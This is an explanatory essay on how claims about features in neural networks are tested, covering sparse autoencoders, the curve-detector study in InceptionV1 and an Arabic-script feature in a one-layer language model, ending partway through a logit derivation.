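# Testing what a feature in a neural network does, example by example

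## What a claim about a feature says and how it is tested

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts automatically. Because nobody sets the weights by hand, nobody knows in advance what the parts of a trained network do. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out by examining the network's internal workings. Researchers in this field often claim that a particular part of a network represents a particular property, such as curves in images, Arabic script or steps of reasoning. Each such claim combines several statements, and a test can support one of them without supporting the others.

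### Tokens, neurons and features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer uses the model's weights to compute new numbers, called activations, from the old ones. The activations change from text to text, even though the weights stay the same. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well that token would fit next, and then turns the logits into probabilities.

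A neuron is one unit in a layer, and it produces one number per token. In the simplest design, a function called ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the neuron is either silent (zero) or firing (above zero). Many newer models use smoother functions that let activations dip below zero.

A neuron can respond to unrelated things, which makes it hard to learn what a network does by examining its neurons one at a time. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each property.

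A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, though. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires for only one context, the model predicts that context's token perfectly and splits its probability equally among the other three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.8). If the neuron fires for two contexts, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 (about 0.7). Training favours the neuron that fires for two contexts because its loss is lower, even though a model with a single neuron has no combinations of neurons to assign to features.

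Researchers disagree about how bad the mixing is in practice. Cammarata, who worked on the early examples, now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread them. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves, and estimates that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job in the language model Qwen3-32B. In the companion study *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave a judge model short written descriptions of neurons. Using these, the judge could tell passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. They still found that some neurons really are polysemantic. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as the learned features that replaced them.

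Those learned features came out of the earlier pessimism. A feature, in the sense used here, is a direction in the space of activations that researchers treat as one unit. A single neuron counts, and so does a weighted combination of hundreds. The standard way to write a layer's activations in terms of features is

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the list of activations on one token, which is 512 numbers in the small model above. The term b is a baseline of 512 numbers that doesn't depend on the text. Each dᵢ is the direction of feature i, a list of 512 numbers scaled to be a vector of length one. The number fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i on this token, and it is zero for most features most of the time. The sign Σ means "add up over all features", and ≈ is used because the sum never matches x exactly. For example, suppose there are two neurons, b is zero, x is (3, 4), and some feature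 has direction (0.6, 0.8). An activation of 5 on that feature then accounts for both numbers in x, though neither neuron alone is the feature.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a decomposition. Its encoder computes the fᵢ(x) from x, and its decoder multiplies each fᵢ(x) by its dᵢ and adds the results to reconstruct x. Training penalises the gap between x and its reconstruction, as well as the total of the fᵢ(x), which pushes most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of activations, and did most of their detailed work on a set of 4,096 features.

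That procedure doesn't examine the model's later output, so an SAE could, in principle, pick up a regularity in the text that the rest of the model ignores. Definitions of "feature" differ on whether this would count as one. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), requires a feature's activation both to predict a concept and to matter causally to it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), treats a feature as just a piece of the space and leaves whether it means anything to be determined by experiment. The looser definition is more convenient here because it doesn't assume what is being tested.

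### Four claims in one label

Suppose a researcher gives a feature the label "French text". Write P for the property, in this case that the text is French. The label then commits the researcher to four things:

- Specificity: the feature fires only when P is present.
- Sensitivity: the feature fires whenever P is present.
- Effect: the feature changes the output in the way P should, here by making French words more likely.
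- Cause: P itself drives the feature, and not something that merely accompanies P.

Bricken and colleagues tried to establish the first three for each feature they studied closely. They put most of their effort into specificity, because a feature that fires only in one rare context can't be polysemantic in the usual way. Nobody expects "only" and "whenever" to hold without exception, so researchers report specificity and sensitivity as percentages and argue about how high they need to be.

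A claim about what a feature does to the output is separate from a claim about when it fires, because the two can involve different concepts. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business and competition but promotes the concept of war in the output. The two fit together in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", but a label based on only one of them would mislead. A neuron can also respond to unrelated concepts yet have the same effect for each. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows a neuron that responds both to the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to the author of the Gospel of John. It looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the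 word "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Evidence leaves the claim about cause open more often than the others. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy case in which a model translating into Spanish has to choose a grammatical gender for "the doctor". In the data, every doctor is male and every male is a doctor, and one neuron makes the model pick the masculine article. That neuron could be labelled a doctor neuron or a male neuron. Both labels predict the same firing on every example, so more of the same data won't show which is right. The difference matters because the doctor label would mean that the model infers gender from profession, which is a bias. Testing which label is right requires a text that separates the two properties,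 such as one about a man who isn't a doctor.

### What each method measures

Example inspection means collecting texts on which the feature fires and reading them. It tests specificity. If a feature is labeled "French" and half the texts aren't French, the label is wrong. People who read only the strongest examples can miss a different pattern among the weak ones, so careful studies sample from several levels of activation. Inspection can't reveal misses, where a text fits the label but the feature doesn't fire, because it covers only texts on which the feature fired. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested for misses by having a language model write new texts resembling a feature's firing examples and checking whether the feature fired on those too. Among 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts,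 and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Bad imitations don't seem to be the reason, because human judges who didn't know which texts were which rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% for real firing examples. So about 6% of these features look well labeled on inspection but miss much of what their label covers.

A proxy is a score that a program computes from the text alone. For a feature that seemed to detect DNA sequences, Bricken and colleagues used log(P(s | DNA) / P(s)), where s is a short string, P(s | DNA) is its probability if someone drew the letters A, T, C and G at random, and P(s) is its probability in the training data as a whole. A positive score means the string is more likely as DNA than as general training text. Because every string has a score, whether or not the feature fires, a proxy can test both specificity and sensitivity over millions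 of tokens. The correlation between this proxy and the feature was 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. It was below 1 partly because the feature detected DNA containing spaces or punctuation that the proxy missed. Finding such errors requires reading the examples where the proxy and the feature disagree. Most properties have no such formula. The researchers say they chose features like DNA and Arabic script partly because these were easy to score, and that text about fantasy games would not be.

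Ablation tests how a feature affects the model's output, rather than when it fires. The researcher sets fᵢ(x) to zero, which subtracts fᵢ(x) dᵢ from the activations, then runs the rest of the model and compares the new logits with the old ones. If the feature was helping to predict French words, their logits should fall. This tests the claimed effect only on texts where the feature fires. On other texts fᵢ(x) is already zero, so ablation changes nothing, whether the label is right or wrong.

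Ablation results also depend on details that are easy to get wrong. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares a naive and a corrected implementation of zeroing an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. The effects measured with the two implementations had almost no correlation (0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. The paper also warns against yes-or-no measures of success, because a model that gets everything right can lose a good deal of confidence before its accuracy changes.

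Attribution estimates a feature's contribution to an output without removing anything. Some versions use gradients, which measure how fast an output changes when an activation changes slightly; others multiply through the weights. In their one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues followed each direction dᵢ through the output weights to see which tokens it makes more likely. This takes little compute and covers the whole vocabulary at once, but it bears on the effect claim only as a prediction of what ablation would do. The prediction can be wrong because the contribution may be too small to matter at the activations that occur, or because the feature may fire only where other features already make those tokens very unlikely. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend checking attribution scores against measured interventions input by input.

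Steering, unlike ablation, adds the feature where it may have been absent. The researcher adds a multiple of dᵢ to the activations, or pins fᵢ at a high value, and reads what the model writes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, contrasts ablation and steering in terms of necessity and sufficiency. Losing a behaviour after ablation suggests the feature was needed for it, and gaining one by steering suggests the feature is enough to produce it in that context. Either edit can push activations to values that no real text produces, and strong steering is especially likely to do so. So steering tests whether the feature can have the labelled effect, which is weaker than showing that it does have it on ordinary text. Labels can still fail this test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave a judge model a feature's label and three sets of texts, one written while they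 steered with that feature and two while they steered with other features, and asked it which set matched the label. For one group of SAE features in the model Gemma 2, labels written from the top firing examples led the judge to the right set 49% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Labels written from the tokens the feature promotes did somewhat better, at about 56%.

None of these methods settles the claim about cause by itself. Ablating the neuron in the translation example would weaken the masculine article whether it was a doctor neuron or a male neuron. Any of the methods becomes more informative on texts where P occurs without the features that usually accompany it, or where those features occur without P.

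### Eight texts, one at a time

All of these measurements can go into one table with a row per text, as in the invented example below. The feature is labeled "French text", and its activation for each text is the highest value it reaches on any token. The output measure is the average next-token logit across a fixed list of common French words. If the label is correct, ablating the feature should lower this average on French texts and leave it unchanged on the others, where the feature should be inactive.

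| No. | Text | French | Activation | Predicted effect of ablation | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Le café est fermé | present | 6 | falls | −5 |
| 2 | Où est la bibliothèque | present | 5 | falls | −3 |
| 3 | Liberté, égalité, | present | 5 | falls | 0 |
| 4 | Née à Lyon, elle | present | 5 | falls | +1 |
| 5 | Il fait froid ce matin | present | 0 | falls | 0 |
| 6 | El niño comió pan | absent | 3 | none | −1 |
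| 7 | She closed the window | absent | 0 | none | 0 |
| 8 | Der Zug ist voll | absent | 0 | none | 0 |

The feature behaves as its label predicts on texts 1 and 2. Text 6 is a false positive because the feature fires on a Spanish sentence, where it also measurably makes French words more likely. A false positive with no effect would still count against specificity, but it would matter less for explaining the model's output.

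Text 5 is a miss. It counts against the feature's sensitivity, but it doesn't show what the feature does when it fires, because zero activation automatically gives a measured effect of zero. The natural next step is to check which other features fire on this text. Bricken and colleagues found that when a main feature occasionally failed to fire, another feature for the same context often fired instead.

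On text 3 the feature fires, but removing it doesn't change the measured output. The model may ignore the feature here, or other parts of the network may have the same effect. The measure may also have missed a change, because the obvious next word is "fraternité", which a list of common words could easily leave out. A second output measure would be worth trying before concluding that the feature has no effect here. On text 4, which is French, the feature is strongly active, but removing it makes French words more likely. An insensitive measure can hide an effect but doesn't normally reverse it, so this row is direct evidence against the effect claim.

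The activation column also shows that the feature fires on texts 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, exactly the texts with accented letters. The label "accented letters" fits all eight rows, while "French text" fits six. A match on eight rows doesn't prove that the accent label is right, but we can test both labels by running the feature on text 1 with its accents removed and on the English sentence "The café is closed", which has an accent. The feature should fire only on the first if it responds to French, and only on the second if it responds to accents.

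Joshi and colleagues separate three questions: whether two things are associated, whether changing one changes the other on average, and whether changing one would have changed the other in a particular case. Rerunning text 1 without the feature answers the third question, but only for that text and that edit. A row alone therefore doesn't support a claim about other French sentences, which would take further evidence or assumptions.

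### Two features with the same averages

Published results often give a correlation and a mean effect instead of the individual rows. We can compare the feature above, A, with a second invented feature, B, on the same eight texts.

| No. | French | A: activation | A: measured effect | B: activation | B: measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | present | 6 | −5 | 8 | −4 |
| 2 | present | 5 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
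| 3 | present | 5 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | present | 5 | +1 | 2 | −1 |
| 5 | present | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 6 | absent | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | absent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | absent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If French texts are scored 1 and all others 0, the correlation between score and activation is 0.63 for both features. The mean effect of ablation is −1 for both. Each feature fires on five texts, and the mean effect on those texts is −1.6 for both, so that average doesn't distinguish them either.

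Row by row, A and B have little in common. B fires on every French text and on nothing else, and each of its effects has the predicted sign. The size of each effect is also predictable, because each unit of activation corresponds to half a logit. With A, the same activation of 5 goes with effects of −3, 0 and +1. B's correlation is no higher than A's only because B fires much more strongly on text 1 than on the other French texts, and that unevenness lowers the correlation just as A's outright errors do.

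Counting rows is better than averaging them, but a count can also mislead. Barez and colleagues propose a measure called coverage, the share of relevant inputs on which an intervention has an effect of at least a chosen size, in either direction. On the five French texts, at a threshold of 1 logit, B's coverage is five out of five and A's is three out of five, including text 4, where the effect is in the wrong direction. At a threshold of 2 logits, A's coverage is higher than B's, at two out of five compared with one out of five.

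## Curve detectors in an image classifier

An early attempt to test a feature claim in many ways concerned one neuron in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. InceptionV1 was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and nothing in its training rewarded it for finding curves. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues went through the network neuron by neuron in *Zoom In* (2020) and found a group that seemed to respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. The same six researchers, with Nick Cammarata as lead author, then published a long study of ten such neurons. They did the most laborious experiments on only one, 3b:379, which is neuron 379 in the layer mixed3b.

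Curve detectors were a good test case because they fall between features that nearly everyone accepts, such as edge detectors, and features that many researchers doubted, such as detectors for ears or faces. Curves are also easy to draw, and the neurons that detect them are only a few layers from the pixels, so researchers can follow their connections back to the image.

InceptionV1 applies each neuron at many positions in an image, so each activation is the neuron's response to one patch. Neuron 3b:379 fires on about 11% of patches. Its average activation before the ReLU is about −200, so it is well short of firing on a typical patch.

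### Causality, generality and purity

The team thought it easy to show that a strong firing reliably goes with a curve. They expected more argument over three other claims:

- Causality: the curve itself makes the neuron fire, and not something that tends to appear alongside curves.
- Generality: the neuron responds to curves of many radii, whatever their colour, brightness or texture.
- Purity: the neuron has no meaningful second job.

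They also claimed that the ten neurons form a family, each preferring a different orientation, and that together they cover the full circle.

Causality is the same as the claim about cause in the "French text" example. Purity is a strict form of specificity, and generality is a part of sensitivity. None of the three corresponds to the claim about effect, because they all concern what makes the neuron fire. A neuron could meet all three perfectly and still have no effect on the rest of the network.

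### Images made to excite the neuron

The first experiment uses feature visualization, in which a program starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the neuron's activation. For 3b:379, the result was always a curve, even when the team rewarded the program for producing varied images. They took this as evidence of causality, because the program adds things to the image only to make the neuron fire more. The result also supports purity, since if the neuron responded equally strongly to two subjects, the images should sometimes show the second one.

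Feature visualization has since become somewhat less trusted. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues built a version of InceptionV1 in which a unit responds to feathers in photographs but produces a picture of a donut under feature visualization. They added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images and switches the unit's input accordingly. Scrambling the visualizations of the whole last layer this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

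Geirhos and colleagues also found a related problem in the original InceptionV1, which nobody had tampered with. They took units in the last layer, each of which stands for a known category, and compared the activations that visualizations and photographs produce throughout the network. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations from a category's visualization resembled those from photographs of that category about as little as the activations from photographs of unrelated things did. Geirhos and colleagues advise researchers to use visualizations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them.

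It is unclear how far this applies to 3b:379. The comparison covered units at the far end of the network, and a curve detector has only a few layers below it in which the two kinds of image could be processed differently. A simpler point from the same work does apply. Knowing where a function peaks doesn't determine its values elsewhere, so a neuron could respond most strongly to curves and still respond weakly to something unrelated. The curve team had already raised this possibility, which is why they turned to photographs.

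People also seem to learn more about a unit from photographs than from synthetic images. In the experiments of *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), participants looked at images that strongly activate a unit, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it. They did better than chance with synthetic reference images, and better still with natural ones.

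### Photographs, and the problem of the clocks

The team sampled ImageNet patches at random from every level of activation, including the negative values that ReLU sets to zero. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the visualization, and weak positive ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Activations near zero came mostly from straight lines and patches without arcs. The most negative values came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. A curve detector should show this kind of steady decline.

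But many of the patches that activate 3b:379 most strongly are pictures of clocks. An activation is a single number for a whole patch, so it doesn't show which part of the patch produced it. A clock detector and a curve detector would both activate strongly on a clock.

To separate the two labels, the team used attribution inside each image. Before ReLU, a neuron's value is a bias plus a contribution from each neuron in the layer below, equal to that lower neuron's activation times its weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on one clock an early curve detector has activation 4 and weight 60, a neuron for printed numerals has activation 5 and weight 2, a detector for the opposite curve has activation 1 and weight −30, and the bias is −50. The total is 240 + 10 − 30 − 50 = 170. The early curve detector contributes 240 of the positive 250, and the numerals contribute 10. If 3b:379 were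 a clock detector, the numerals should contribute far more.

To picture these contributions, the team generated an image for each photograph that excites the lower neurons in proportion to their contributions. The images showed curves, and the team concluded that clocks were not misleading them. The sum of the contributions is very nearly exact, but Olah and colleagues mention that their multiplied-out weights leave out a narrow intermediate step, with its own ReLU, in the connection to these neurons. Later comparisons of attribution with ablation found that such shortcuts cause more problems over longer stretches of a network.

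The neuron responds slightly more when small lines run perpendicular to the curve, an effect the team called combing. One of several explanations they considered is that important curves in photographs often have such lines, like the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face. If so, clocks in the training images may have influenced the neuron, and the label "curve", though good, leaves out a little of what the neuron learned.

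### Eight hundred labels and a question of weighting

To measure the match, Cammarata sorted more than 800 patches by hand, without seeing their activations, into four groups: curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. The sample contained equal numbers of patches from each activation band of width 100. The groups separated well by activation, with few unrelated images at the highest activations.

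Many patches that made the neuron fire were in neither of the two curve groups. The team looked at the attribution pictures for these patches and found faint curves in many of them. Cammarata had struggled to see such curves after staring at hundreds of similar images, because afterimages made it hard to tell a faint arc from an illusion. The team suggested that the neuron was better than a person at detecting curves in these cases.

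This may be true, but it's a weak part of the argument. The study's lead author did all the labelling. Hiding the activations from him protected against one kind of bias, but without a second labeller we can't tell how often two people would agree. The correction also relied on the neuron's own inputs, which come mainly from line detectors and earlier curve detectors. A picture built from those inputs will tend to contain lines and curves whatever the patch shows. It would have been a more independent check to have new people label the disputed patches, mixed with patches that did not activate the neuron.

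A second difficulty was that sampling equal numbers of patches from each band makes strong activations look common, when they are extremely rare in ImageNet. The strong activations almost disappear from the chart when the patches are reweighted to their true frequency, and most of the patches labelled as curves are then ones where the neuron fired weakly or not at all. The team attributed this partly to labelling errors, which have a large effect on counts of rare things, and therefore did not report precision and recall (the specificity and sensitivity of the previous section).

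They proposed weighting each patch by its contribution to the neuron's expected activation, that is, its average over the whole dataset. A level of activation contributes its value multiplied by how often it occurs. Here is an invented sample of 1,000 patches, where "curves" includes imperfect ones:

| Patches | Activation of each | Curves among them | Summed activation | Part due to curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
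| 890 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 50 | 20 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 500 | 9 | 5,000 | 4,500 |

The neuron fires on 110 patches, of which 29 are curves, so a plain count gives a specificity of 26%. Activation totals 10,000 across 1,000 patches, so the expected activation is 10. Curves account for 5,500 of that total, or 55%. The ten strong patches make up 9% of the firings but half of the total activation.

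I chose those numbers to match the team's actual result of 55% for curves and imperfect curves combined. Larger activations get more weight because they pass more on to the next layer. Some layers keep only the highest value in each neighbourhood, which would make strong activations matter even more, so the team called their measure conservative.

Still, the other 45% of the average activation comes from patches that Cammarata did not label as curves of the right kind, which the team attributed to mistaken labels and noisy images. The weighting also ignores patches where the neuron does not fire. In the invented sample, the neuron misses 60 of 89 curves, but the figure would still be 55% if it missed none or 600. The figure is therefore evidence of purity, but not of whether the neuron fires whenever a curve is present.

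### Turning photographs and drawing curves

Two further experiments changed the images instead of collecting them. In the first, the team rotated photographs that activate one curve detector. As that neuron's activation fell, the activation of the neuron tuned to the next orientation rose, and each traced a bell-shaped tuning curve. The activations changed with the direction of the arc, while rotation left most of the image's content the same. For example, a piece of a clock is still a piece of a clock when it's upside down.

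The second experiment used drawn curves, with orientation and curvature varied step by step. I find this the most convincing part of the study, because a plain drawn arc contains no clock, wheel or other object that usually comes with curves. Some of the drawings drove activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). The drawings that produced the strongest activations had about the same orientation and curvature as the image from feature visualization. Changing the colours or filling in the shape made little difference. The experiment therefore supports both causality and a good deal of generality.

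It also allowed the team to test shapes that resemble curves. A neuron that fires for curves of many radii might respond to any shape with the right orientation. Straight edges, which are curves of infinite radius, did partially excite the detectors within a narrow band of orientations. So the team also tested angles. An angle excited the neuron when one of its two arms lined up with the preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle came closest to that curve's shape. When the team rounded the corner in stages, turning the angle into an arc, the peak activation rose at every stage.

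In the same drawings, changes in orientation or curvature too small for a person to notice could move the activation by several standard deviations. The team called the detectors fragile and expected worse from changes to individual pixels, because there are far more ways to make them. Going by the label "curve", one would expect two drawings that look the same to produce the same activation, but the measured values are sometimes far apart. The smooth tuning curves don't show this. The neuron still detects curves in the ordinary sense, but the label isn't enough to predict its activation on a particular image with much precision.

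### What the neuron does further on

None of these experiments turns off 3b:379 and measures the effect on the classifier's output. They show which drawn, photographed or synthesised images activate the neuron, but not how later layers use that activation.

The evidence for how the network uses the curve detectors comes from reading weights. Olah and colleagues report that the neurons that take input from them detect things that naturally involve curves, such as circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, and that the connections are arranged as expected. This makes it plausible that the network uses 3b:379 as a curve detector, but measuring how much any classification depends on that neuron would take an ablation.

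Reading the weights in the other direction, from the pixels up, gives stronger support. At each point along the preferred curve, 3b's curve detectors receive positive weights from earlier detectors with a similar orientation and negative weights from those with the opposite one. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), researchers used this understanding to build a replacement, a small network whose weights they set by hand. Its neurons approximated the originals on drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations. The replacement handled colours and textures less well, so it reproduced the main algorithm but not everything that makes the original work on photographs. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a similar construction in a vision transformer, a very different kind of image model, and traces a curve feature back through line detectors to simple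 colour contrasts.

The ten neurons did not cover every orientation, and the original study noted that "double curve" neurons, which respond to two quite different orientations, helped to fill the gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same layers and repeated the drawn-curve test on the resulting features. Some matched the known neurons, and others filled gaps where no single neuron responded. One double-curve neuron split mainly into two ordinary curve features and a remaining double-curve feature, which shrank as the penalty for using many features increased. The case for 3b:379 still held, but the ten neurons were not the network's full set of curve detectors.

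### Whether most neurons have one job

Some neurons are harder to explain than curve detectors. *Zoom In* also described a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues stated that no subtle shared trait explained it. Cammarata, a co-author, now attributes the response to a V shape that cats and cars have in common, according to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). A test modelled on the drawing experiment could help decide between the two explanations by showing the neuron plain V shapes, and then cats and cars with the V obscured.

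His other correction concerns how later layers use a feature. The 2020 essay described a car detector whose output spread into a group of neurons that mostly detected dogs, and interpreted this as the network storing "car" in a combination of neurons that later layers could recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses the combination. He attributes the incoherence of InceptionV1's late layers to the model's architecture and to weak tools. He retrained the model with ordinary improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of last-layer neurons easy to interpret, up from almost none.

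He estimates that in language models, about 90% of neuron halves have one main job, a further 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% have jobs that nobody yet understands. These shares depend on how far down the activation range one looks. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, and whether those count as a second job is partly subjective. The curve team faced the same question about their detectors' weak firings.

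Tigges and colleagues tested whether weak firings matter. In the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied to zero on each pass, and the model's loss (its prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. This supports giving strong firings more weight, at least in this model. They also had AI agents write text based on a neuron's description. The text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, much as the drawn arcs had done for the curve detectors.

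One model is limited evidence, however. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models, with the allowed rise in loss fixed at 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept per token grew from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron has a single function, explaining one prediction may require mentioning a great many neurons.

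Unlike the curve study, Shone and Dunlap's study examines what neurons contribute to the output and tests hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They also found that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at the same moment, although a neuron could still do different jobs in different texts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, they found, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

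The broader conclusion is still disputed. In the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings is understood. Cammarata presents the conclusion as a working hypothesis. The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and inneratom-ai plans to test it with a separate labelling study.

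## The Arabic-script feature in a one-layer language model

The curve study did not test how its neuron affects the network's output. This effect is easier to test in a language model, because the text shows which token the model should have predicted. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, used this to test a feature for Arabic script. They checked when it fires, what happens when they remove it or force it on, whether any single neuron does the same job, and whether a second model contains the same feature.

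The model is a small version of the transformer, the standard design for language models. It has one attention layer, which moves information between tokens, followed by one layer of 512 neurons. It was trained on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection. The feature is called A/1/3450, where A is the model, 1 is the SAE with 4,096 features, and 3450 is the feature's number in that SAE.

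The feature fires on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which are different languages written in the same script. This counts against the label "Arabic language". Arabic written in Latin letters would be a good further test, since a script feature should not fire on it.

### Scoring a string for Arabic script

To test the label on millions of tokens, the team needed a proxy. They used the same kind of likelihood ratio as for DNA:

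log( P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) )

Here P(s | Arabic script) is the probability of the string s within Arabic-script text. Arabic words aren't random letters, so the team used Bayes' rule to calculate it:

P(s | Arabic script) = P(Arabic script | s) × P(s) / P(Arabic script)

Dividing both sides by P(s) removes the term that is hard to estimate. The proxy becomes

log( P(Arabic script | s) / P(Arabic script) )

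A program can compute P(Arabic script | s) by checking the characters in s. Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters of the world's scripts, keeps Arabic letters in their own blocks. The team set the probability to 1 if every character in s comes from those blocks, and to 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise.

The invented text "Title: كتاب." contains the Arabic word *kitab* ("book"), assumed here to be a single token with no space attached. About 0.13% of training tokens are in Arabic script, so P(Arabic script) is roughly 0.0013. For the string كتاب alone, the proxy is log(1 / 0.0013), or about 6.6 using natural logarithms. For "Title: كتاب", which contains Latin letters, it is log(10⁻¹⁰ / 0.0013), or about −16.4. The team scored each token by the highest proxy value among the strings that end with it, so this token gets 6.6.

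The full stop gets −16.4 because it is outside the Arabic blocks, and it would get this value even at the end of a sentence written entirely in Arabic. The proxy is therefore close to a yes-or-no check on whether the characters are Arabic, and it is known to be unreliable for spaces and punctuation.

Some tokens are only part of a character. For instance, the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits the letter ث into two. For each of these partial tokens, the team sampled occurrences and counted how many belonged to Arabic script. If 30% did, the proxy would be log(0.3 / 0.0013), or about 5.4.

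### When the feature fires

As measured by the proxy, 81% of the tokens on which A/1/3450 fires are in Arabic script, about 620 times the script's share of the training data. The figure is only 25% among the weakest activations but 98% among activations above 5.

Bricken and colleagues offered three possible explanations for the weak firings on other text:

- The proxy may be wrong, as it is for punctuation. In one example, the feature fired on a line break that the proxy scored as non-Arabic.
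- The model may be unsure. If activation tracks confidence, some weak activations should be mistakes, especially in a model this small.
- The SAE may have too few features. Properties without a feature of their own could then appear as weak activity in features meant for something else.

Reading the examples can confirm the first explanation, but it doesn't easily separate the second from the third. The team argued that the weak firings matter less anyway, because a feature's effect on the logits in a one-layer model is nearly proportional to its activation. They also weighted each activation by its size, as the curve team had done, and found that most of the feature's total activation came from Arabic script.

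The correlation between the feature's activation and the proxy, cut off at zero, was 0.74 over about 40 million tokens. This measure counts misses as well as false positives.

When two yes-or-no scores both mark something rare, their correlation is close to √(specificity × sensitivity). If A/1/3450 were either on or off, a specificity of 81% and a correlation of 0.74 would imply a sensitivity of about 68%. The real feature varies in strength, which can raise or lower the correlation, so 68% is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that the feature misses a good deal of Arabic script.

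### The missing "al-"

In a random sample of examples, the feature failed to fire on five occurrences of ال ("al-"), the Arabic equivalent of "the". Another feature for Arabic script, A/1/3134, fired in exactly those five places instead. Similarly, when a character is split into pieces, A/1/3450 typically fires only on the last piece, and A/1/3399 fires on the first.

So the label "Arabic script" is too broad for A/1/3450 alone, although it describes the group of features well. A detector that used only A/1/3450 would miss every "al-" in that sample.

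Larger SAEs tend to split one feature into several, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. Their SAE with 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and two symbols. The SAE with 4,096 features had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Tian and colleagues later found that average sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider, across seven types of SAE. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature stops firing where a more specific one does. For example, a "math" feature might not fire on algebra because an "algebra" feature fires instead. The "al-" misses look like feature absorption, though Bricken and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

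### From a feature to the next token

None of this shows that the model uses the feature. To work out how the feature should affect the output, the team traced its direction through the rest of the network, which is short in this model.

The feature's direction dᵢ is a list of 512 numbers, one per neuron. When the feature has activation fᵢ, it contributes fᵢdᵢ to the neurons' activations. Three steps turn this contribution into logits:

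1. A weight matrix called W_down converts the 512 numbers into 128, which the model adds to its running summary of the text at that token.
2. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the 128 numbers from each of them and then rescales the result. The matrix π does the subtraction, and the diagonal matrix L approximates the rescaling.
3. The matrix W_unembed converts the 128 numbers into one logit for each token in the vocabulary.

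Put together, the feature's contribution to the logits is approximately

fᵢ × (dᵢ W_down π L W_unembed)

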